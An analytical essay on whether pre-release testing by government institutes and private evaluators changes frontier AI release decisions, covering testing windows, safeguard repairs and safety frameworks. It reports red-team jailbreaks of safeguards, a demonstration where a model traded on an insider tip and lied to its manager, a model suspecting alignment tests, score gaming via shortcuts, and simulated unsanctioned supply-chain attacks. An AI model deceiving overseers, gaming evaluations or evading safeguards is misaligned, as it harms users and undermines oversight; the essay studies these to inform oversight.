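# Whether early access for regulators and reviewers changes frontier model release decisions

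## Who sees a frontier model before release, and what they can change

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. Few companies train them. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Before releasing a new model to the public, a developer often lets outside reviewers test it. The reviewers work for government institutes, non-profit organisations or private security firms. They try to find out whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards against misuse work. These safeguards are training that makes the model refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs, and monitoring of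 accounts.

Early access of this kind became organised only in late 2023. In Britain and the United States it rests on voluntary agreements, and the developer still decides whether to release a model, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Observers disagree about whether early access changes these release decisions. Much of the evidence is confidential, and people often mean different things by a "change".

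### From training to general release

Developers differ in their procedures and publish only parts of them, but the order of events is broadly similar.

Training comes first and can take months. The model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, and the developer then trains it in further rounds to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. This process produces several saved versions, some without the refusal training. Evaluators call the versions without refusal training "helpful-only" and are eager to test them, because when a model refuses a question about pathogens, they can't tell whether it could have answered.

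Once a version looks nearly good enough to release, the developer's own staff test it. They run question sets on subjects like virology, give the model practice hacking tasks, and have people attack its safeguards (red-teaming). Training may continue during testing, so the released version can differ from the one tested.

The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published document that says which safeguards each risk requires before release. These frameworks are usually based on capability thresholds. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post by the AI Safety Institute, the British government's testing body, defines a threshold as a specific ability that points to a potentially severe risk, that evaluators could test for, and that should trigger certain protective measures. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and someone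 has to judge whether the existing ones are strong enough.

That judgement goes to senior executives, and at some companies to the board or one of its committees. Commercial pressure is heaviest around this point. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which a company competing on capability and speed also decides when its own product is too risky to sell. They say safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet the launch date.

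After sign-off, a developer may release the model first to chosen customers or security specialists and later to everyone. General release usually comes with a system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's tests and known risks. Developers keep changing the product afterwards, and Brundage and colleagues say they often do so without giving outsiders access to reassess it.

Outsiders usually come in between the near-final version and general release, while the developer's own tests are still running or have just ended. The time from a reviewer's first access to the planned release is the testing window. What a reviewer can do in it depends on its length, and the AI Safety Institute has set out how long its own work takes:

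- Light tests run automatically and need a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked the results and written them up.
- Standard tests follow if the light ones suggest a worrying jump in ability. They add manual work, such as tailored attempts to draw out what the model can do and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests bring in full expert red-teaming, and sometimes trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They take several weeks.

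The three tiers take a month or more if they are run one after another. A developer that allows ten days will get the light tier and perhaps the start of the standard one. The institute has low confidence that light tests reach the limit of a model's abilities, so a clean result from a short testing period is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

Because time is short, the institute writes its test plans and draft reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the final one, but it concedes that nobody has settled how similar they must be. Testing early gives the developer more time to act on the results, but the released model may differ from the one tested.

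Depth of access also matters. The institute asks for the helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, though a few collaborations with government institutes provided more, such as internal documentation. Embedded assessment would go further, giving outsiders employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

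### The reviewers and their authority

A regulator is a public body with legal power over a product, as a medicines agency has over a drug. The organisations that test frontier models before release in Britain and the United States, including the two government ones, are not regulators.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for any release decisions. In explaining its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called its work a "secondary check" and a "supplementary layer of oversight". It does not vouch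 for the accuracy of the feedback it gives, and it does not aim to declare any system "safe".

Official descriptions of the institute's role have since become more ambitious. The institute now writes that close collaboration lets it support companies' "safety-related decisions", and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's findings have strengthened safeguards in real systems and helped companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". In these documents, the institute and the government that funds it claim influence over companies' decisions but no authority over releases.

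The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. In May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*; lawmakers had drafted bills to grant it but passed none. CAISI can test what developers hand over and tell them what it found. It can also do work that a private firm would struggle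 to match, such as testing in classified settings with specialists from other parts of the government.

The private reviewers include METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that studies how far models can act on their own. For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, it helped the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) demonstrate an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. The agent was told only to steal a student volunteer's login details. According to AISI, in one run it researched the student accurately and drafted a plausible email, then got stuck setting up the email account and the fake university website. Apollo Research concentrates on deception. In its demonstration, a model trading shares for a fictional company received an illegal insider tip and used it 70% of the time, frequently lying about it when the simulated manager asked. Both organisations presented these as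 demonstrations under artificial conditions, but the demonstrations give a fair idea of what such reviewers look for.

Commercial firms also test models. One of them, Irregular, specialises in security. Testing carries its own risks, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that a misconfigured Irregular test let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service.

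Private reviewers have only the rights their contracts give them. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and mostly confidential. They say developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, while evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who are well placed to know this but also have a stake in the paper's argument for stronger auditing.

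Every reviewer has information. A government institute can report a finding to ministers and security agencies, and a private evaluator can publish its findings if its contract permits. Either can make it awkward for a developer to ignore a warning, though a reviewer who presses the developer too aggressively may not get access to the next model.

### The access agreements, 2023 to 2026

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had already promised the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to their latest models before release. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the European Union met the leading developers and agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. The chair's statement from that session, the UK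 government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaves developers responsible for devising tests and fixing the problems they find. Governments recognised that they have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test the models. The statement contains no procedure for a test that goes badly and gives no government the power to hold back a model. AISI reported by 5 February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

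The United States followed on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that such memoranda are not legally binding.

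The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security, but the institute continued testing models. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, although its list of five omits Meta, which had attended the Bletchley summit.

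NIST's stated purpose shifted between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it wrote mostly about safety research and model improvements. In 2026 it still mentioned "voluntary product improvements", but it also added the government's own understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. A reviewer can serve the new purpose well without changing any release, so the number of evaluations is a poor measure of influence over developers.

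President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release access to frontier models in June 2026. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not release it to the public at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that UK AISI was getting pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and he left open the possibility of legislation, eWeek reported. By late September, Kelly (2026) was writing that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the institute, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

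### What counts as a change

Reviewers can affect a release in ways that range from trivial to drastic, listed below roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer.

| Outcome | What the developer does | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Releases the model as planned | At most a mention of the reviewer in the system card |
| Changed risk statement | Rewrites its account of a danger, for instance by assigning the model a higher risk level | The final text, seldom the earlier draft |
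| Repaired safeguard | Fixes a weakness, such as a trick that gets past the model's refusals, before release | A short description, if developer and reviewer choose to publish one |
| Staged release | Gives the model to selected users first and to others later | The access rules, though not always the reason for them |
| Delay | Moves the release to a later date | Little, unless the original date was public |
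| Cancellation | Never releases the model | Little, unless the developer had announced the model |
| Withdrawal after release | Takes the model away from people who already use it | Nearly everything except the deliberations |

The burden a change places on the developer is a rough guide to how hard the decision was, but it does not reliably show how much the change improves safety. Fixing a serious vulnerability in two days does more good than delaying release for a month without fixing anything. One finding can also have several outcomes at once, since a developer may restrict access while it works on a repair.

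Reviewers may have had an effect even if the model was released, because release rules out only one outcome in the table, cancellation. The most common useful result of a test may well be a repair that few people outside the company ever hear about. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI have found safety issues that developers then addressed before release.

Even a complete set of test reports would not show some effects of outside review. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model may invest in better safeguards months beforehand, leaving them little to find. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviews can work this way, but they do not measure the effect. If they are right, a very effective review could look pointless because it finds few problems. A useless review could also find few problems, so showing deterrence requires separate evidence, such as a change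 in how a developer prepares for launch once outside testing begins.

What happens to a model after an outside review is not necessarily a result of that review. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations include some of advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. A finding may have held one of them back, but the developers may equally have still been working on them or have dropped them for a better version. Attributing a change to a reviewer requires knowing what the developer planned before the test, what the reviewer told it, and whether the developer's own staff had already found the same fault. The public record rarely contains all of that.

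There are four main positions on whether early access changes release decisions. The one most favourable to the present system is that reviewers improve releases by finding faults while the developer still has time to fix them. Sceptics answer that reviewers typically arrive after the developer has largely decided, and that their findings change the documentation more than the model. Others think early access will reliably change decisions only when a public body has the legal power to refuse a release. Some observers of Washington believe the US government already has something close to that power, because developers treat its access as a licence they would be unwise to launch without, even though no statute requires it.

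## The view that reviewers improve a release by finding faults in time

A reviewer with no power to stop a release can still improve it, provided the developer wants to fix the faults the reviewer finds. UK AISI, CAISI and the companies that work with them rarely say this so directly, but they assume it in their accounts of working together.

On this view, a developer has good reason to want to learn about faults early. It loses customers if its product lets a stranger take over their accounts, and its own safety framework requires working safeguards before it releases a model that might be dangerous. Its staff may not be able to find these faults themselves, because people who build a defence tend to be poor at imagining how it fails, and government testers know things about weapons and intelligence work that few AI engineers have come across. If the testers report a fault privately while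 there is still time, the developer can fix it easily and nobody has to argue about the launch date.

Computer security has used a similar arrangement for decades. An outside researcher tells a software company about a flaw, the company patches it, and the researcher publishes afterwards. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute published a post, produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on how far that practice can apply to AI safeguards. The institute had some experience to draw on by then, because the best-documented repairs date from that summer.

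### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and use a user's connected files. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which meant it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no definitive evidence of this and chose the higher level as a precaution. That level required extra safeguards, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added automated monitors to block dangerous exchanges, and set up a process for banning users who kept trying.

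UK AISI started attacking these defences in May, about two months before the launch. The testers first worked on an older model, o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds they found seven universal attacks, which are single patterns that get past a system's safeguards on many different requests. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says in the card that it had patched all of them and will share the updated system with the testers for further testing, so the independent check was incomplete at launch.

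The work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI over the whole period, presumably including the original seven. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. It also kept a set of UK AISI's attacks and measured its monitors against them, which is more useful than a patch because it lets engineers notice if an old weakness returns. One group of reports concerned product settings that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. The testers found these by examining the whole product, and a test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

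OpenAI does not date the individual repairs, so it is unclear how many were in place when ChatGPT Agent launched, how many were ready for GPT-5 and how many came later. It does report UK AISI's overall judgement that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

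Private reviewers also found faults. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three ways to get past some, but not all, of its defences. OpenAI also recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who filed 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either patched each of these 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The system card does not give the number in each group, which matters because a developer can also dismiss a reported fault by deciding that its policy allows the content.

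CAISI made its best-known finding after the release of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given it early access, which the CAISI team used to learn how the system was built. The team then attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first believed OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

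Supporters of early access often cite that one-day repair, which does show that the developer wanted to hear about the problem. It doesn't show that a release decision changed, because customers already had the product and a hostile expert could have found the flaws first. Early access still helped, by OpenAI's account, because the team already knew the product's architecture when it came to the released version. The episode is also evidence against short testing windows, because a team with ten days might well have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

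### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its account on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before deployment, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment.

Anthropic patched weaknesses that let misleading text in a conversation defeat the classifiers, and it improved its detection and filtering after findings about disguised requests. Anthropic says that after a universal attack exposed a whole class of weakness, it restructured the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching the single case. If that description is accurate, the restructuring is the largest technical change that either company credits to a government reviewer in these accounts. Anthropic was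 still using another universal attack, which the testers had recently produced with an automated system, to improve its defences.

Anthropic's account is less precise than OpenAI's. It doesn't give the number of reports or the time from report to repair, and it doesn't match individual findings to releases, so the restructuring may have come before Opus 4, between the two models or after both. Anthropic also credits the institutes with more general help, such as questioning what evidence its threat models needed and how quickly it could respond to an attack. Such advice could affect later releases more than any patch, but its effects are hard to trace.

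In another project, government specialists helped build a safeguard from the start. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic runs it on real Claude traffic and says early data suggest it works well. Few private evaluators could legally have contributed the same knowledge.

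### What made the reports useful

Both companies attribute the results to access far beyond what an ordinary user has. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and its monitoring models' written reasoning about the conversations they judged. It also switched off selected protections during testing, including the system that bans accounts. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, together with design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and the scores that its classifiers gave each attempt. With those scores, a tester can tell at once whether a change of approach is working, instead of having to guess from refusals as an outsider would.

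OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of the advantages this access gives testers, and would find some of the failures much harder to come across. The number of faults found therefore overstates the number of attacks the repairs prevented. Giving testers this access still seems good for the public, since they have only a few weeks to find faults that anyone can look for indefinitely after launch.

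Repeated testing mattered as much as access. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what UK AISI had found. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. Both companies conclude that testers find more through a lasting relationship than through a single test before launch, and OpenAI says its biosecurity work with UK AISI was not tied to one release. On this evidence, early access works better as a standing arrangement than as an inspection just before launch.

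OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a given attacker, or that it outperforms another model. Each claim needs a different set-up. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A poor harness or a small budget of tokens (small units of text) can hide an ability. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

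The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then read the transcripts, found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might lead to restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. Apollo could see this because OpenAI has let Apollo and METR read such reasoning since GPT-5.

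All this helps the case for voluntary access, because engineers will act on a finding rather than dispute it if they can reproduce and interpret it. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This guards against weak tests but gives the company some say in how outsiders measure its products. The playbook has no rules for what happens after a reviewer finds a fault, such as a deadline for repair or a second test before launch.

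### A repair that UK AISI could not check

The launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed that gap. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version representative of the launch model and another with fewer refusals on cyber questions. UK AISI found a universal attack on the cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI says in the system card that it made several updates to the safeguards afterwards. UK AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI had provided had a configuration problem.

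UK AISI found a serious fault before release and OpenAI responded, as should happen under the cooperative model. No one outside OpenAI knows whether the response was adequate. Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity attacks from those campaigns. That is reassuring about those attacks but does not show whether the configuration blocked UK AISI's. The card does not say how long a corrected test would have taken or whether anyone proposed waiting for one. OpenAI's playbook, published five weeks later, cites the same UK AISI test as an example of strong attack testing without mentioning that the repair went unverified.

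In OpenAI's defence, the playbook rightly notes that a test can overstate a danger if it gives an attacker too much time or money. But six hours is not much time for a determined criminal group, and the card describes the attack as working universally. A developer that values finding faults before release should also want to confirm before release that they have been fixed.

### Evidence from the parties themselves

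Nearly everything above comes from companies describing their own products. The institutes have confirmed the collaboration only in general terms. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanks both companies for in-depth access and refers readers to their posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the same two posts. Even UK AISI's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger is reported in OpenAI's words.

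Neither institute disputes these accounts, and a company would have little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. The accounts are more likely to be selective, because companies have more reason to describe faults they repaired than faults they argued about or left alone. OpenAI says it "triaged" UK AISI's reports, meaning it sorted them by urgency. It gives examples of repairs but no total, so the share of reports that led to a repair is unknown. Private evaluators can't easily fill the gap, because OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

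The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes unwelcome results about models from companies it depends on for access. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. This is good evidence that AISI has some independence, but a report on a model's behaviour doesn't show what the developer did with an earlier private warning.

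OpenAI's record on gpt-oss is a better template for that purpose. Anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further, so OpenAI can't recall them or patch every copy after release. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious actor could make them. OpenAI ran the training experiments itself, because few outsiders have the computing power, and asked external experts to review the method over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can see both, which they can't in the accounts of work with the institutes.

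### Whether a repaired safeguard is a changed release

Critics can accept that every repair described here took place and still say that none of them changed a release decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic released Opus 4 and 4.1, and neither company says in the published record that a finding by UK AISI or CAISI changed a launch date or kept one of these models from any group of customers. In its post on external testing, OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", but the examples it gives are improved methods and additional evidence. The UK government claims the same influence in its factsheet and doesn't name a decision either.

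Defenders reply that the critics have defined a release decision too narrowly. Developers choose the safeguards as well as the date, and a model with weak safeguards is a different product from the same model with strong ones. OpenAI's procedures support this view. For ChatGPT Agent, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which informed the company's safety advisory group's finding that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. OpenAI describes the same step in the system card for GPT-5. UK AISI's attacks helped shape the safeguards that the group assessed, so its work contributed to the judgement on which release depended.

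The reply is right that a release decision includes the safeguards as well as the date. Safeguards determine what the public can do with a model on the first day, and for most people that matters more than whether it is released in July or August. But by helping a developer strengthen its safeguards, a reviewer also makes it easier for the advisory group to approve the launch. A reviewer who is good at this work will see more models released, in better condition, and will rarely see one held back. That is a success if the repaired safeguards are good enough, but if they aren't, the reviewer has helped produce the evidence for going ahead. The companies' accounts are not enough to determine how much the developer would have repaired without outside help.

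Outside advice can also affect who gets access to a capability. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked a panel of cybersecurity advisers where its safeguards might obstruct legitimate defenders. They recommended keeping many kinds of authorised vulnerability research open to everyone, and said that some advanced work may be too sensitive for general use but should remain available to verified defenders. OpenAI says it is using this advice to refine the boundary between general access and its programme for trusted users.

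This view is strongest for misuse by customers. That danger grows once customers have access, so a fix made the day before launch is still in time, and a quick fix afterwards limits the damage. OpenAI has come to rely on fixes both before and after launch. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal attacks, and that it continues to test and fix the model while people use it.

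Other dangers can arise inside the company months before a launch. A model might sabotage its developer's research, or thieves might steal its weights, the files of numbers that make it work. METR evaluated GPT-5 for these risks over three weeks and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose them. It added that if it had found otherwise, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. METR wants such assessments done before or during training, or with enough margin to cover the next stage of development.

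## The view that reviewers are consulted after the decision

METR pointed out that if it had found GPT-5 capable of sabotage or theft, the warning would have come too late. Critics of the present system make a similar complaint about ordinary launches. They say that developers show a model to outsiders only when it is nearly finished, after executives have chosen a launch date, sales staff have promised the model to large customers, and the publicity is ready. A reviewer who reports a serious problem at that stage is asking the company to undo all of this. The company can more easily add a paragraph to the system card, tighten a filter or assign a higher risk level, and then launch on schedule.

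Critics who hold this view need not assume that the developer is acting in bad faith. Its staff may read the report carefully and fix what they can in the days left before release. Critics can also accept that repairing a safeguard changes the release. Their claim is about whether the model comes out, when, and to whom.

Launch plans are confidential, so critics can rarely show directly that the release decision came before the review. They instead cite how little time reviewers get and how little developers' safety frameworks require anyone to do about outside findings.

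### How long reviewers have had

The early record supports this view. Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not given the British institute a model to test before release. The institute had said in February that its pre-deployment testing was under way, so presumably at least one developer was cooperating. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automation.

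Those reports relied heavily on unnamed insiders, and the one about GPT-4o mainly concerned OpenAI's own testers. Published documents now give some of the review periods directly. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed public evaluation reports and set out a range for how long outside reviewers might get before release, from no access to more than 20 business days. They found no developer that appears to have reached the top of that range, and they describe the usual allowance as days rather than weeks.

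The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, at least that much time is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks.

For 2026, the most useful evidence is a company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks" rather than the longer options of more than three weeks or more than five.

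| Model | Reviewer | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | UK AISI | About two months, beginning with an older model | OpenAI's system card |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | FAR.AI | Two weeks, with 40 hours of testing | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
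| Flagship models of two developers (2026) | The evaluator with the longest access | More than two weeks | Future of Life Institute |

UK AISI had both the longest and the shortest of these windows in the same year, from different developers. Whether its two months on ChatGPT Agent are an exception to the 20-day ceiling depends on whether one counts the first part of that time, which the testers spent attacking o3. With Sonnet 4.5, they had less time than the institute needs to run and write up even its light tests, but they already had some experience from working on Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 and 4.1.

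Every window in the table was three weeks or shorter, except UK AISI's for ChatGPT Agent. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They have time for basic prompting, standard attacks and public benchmarks, but seldom for designing a new test, adapting an old one to the model, building a suitable harness, or repeating a run that failed for technical reasons. These estimates assume the same number of evaluators for every window length, so a larger team might do better.

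A short review can leave a question open, as the test of Sonnet 4.5 shows. The model had a low rate of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that it might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer's full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell whether this was the reason. But they point out that evaluators with only a few days are unlikely to get through much extra documentation, so providing more of it may achieve little. Deeper access to the model itself makes up for some of the lost time. For instance, evaluators who can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word need fewer samples to get a statistically reliable result.

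### Whether a short window shows that the decision came first

A developer that first gives a reviewer access six days before launch has left no time for retraining or a second round of tests. Either it expects the reviewer to find nothing serious, or it is willing to postpone. The critics assume it expects nothing serious, and they are probably right about most launches, but the developer may have good reason to expect this if its own staff have been testing for months. The six-day window shows how much the developer planned to change in response to outsiders, but not what it would do if a reviewer found a serious problem.

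Longer windows would not necessarily answer the complaint. If the 20 business days begin after the company has announced a release date to its customers, reviewers will do better work but still face that date when they finish. The critics care about when the window falls in the developer's planning, which none of the published figures include.

Late testing also has a practical justification, because a model can keep changing after reviewers get it. Charnock and colleagues count this against long access windows. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta said that they had released the same version of their latest flagship that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind reported "very minor" further training between that round and release, which the summary in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned. A developer can guarantee that the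 tested and released versions are identical only by testing at the very end, when the critics say it is too late.

One answer in the same survey directly supports the critics. OpenAI said that outsiders completed their safety tests after the company had put the model into broad internal use, meaning that many of its teams already had it for normal work. The decision to deploy the model to staff doesn't prove anything about the public launch date, but it is the decision that matters for dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI also told the institute that it is strengthening its internal safeguards, and that an automated monitor reviews the work of its standard internal coding agents.

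### What safety frameworks require after an outside finding

The length of the window would matter less if developers had promised in writing to answer every serious outside finding before launch. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies and found few such commitments. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with the four areas weighted equally. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two other researchers then checked the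 scores for consistency.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low totals are less informative than the differences between criteria. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company makes its go/no-go decisions, which was the strongest part of their decision-making. Most companies have therefore written down who decides and on what basis. The role of outsiders is much weaker:

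- All 12 frameworks scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with outside findings, meaning a promise that evaluators can write their reports independently and without suppression.
- No framework scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to the company's plans for testing capabilities.
- Only OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, described any outside verification that safeguards against misuse are sufficient, and both left it to their own discretion.

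The zero for non-interference concerns what evaluators may write and doesn't measure whether the company listens. Still, a company finds it easier to ignore a warning that nobody else will read. Brundage and colleagues note that public information seldom shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative result.

Almost everyone who makes release decisions is an insider. At OpenAI, the safety advisory group only makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can also decide without it, though a committee of the board can reverse the decision. At Amazon, evaluators report a model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of its development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Before deployment, they send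 the decision and any external feedback to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. This partly answers the critics, because people who don't run the product see outsiders' objections, but the outsiders still don't have a vote.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, so the more recent grades from the Future of Life Institute are a better guide to the current position. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas. Seven independent experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies, none of which has published a framework, received a D− or an F. The two gradings agree that Anthropic and OpenAI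 lead, but they aren't independent of each other, because the institute used SaferAI's headings and drew on its evidence for this part of the index. (SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third in its own grading, as it discloses.)

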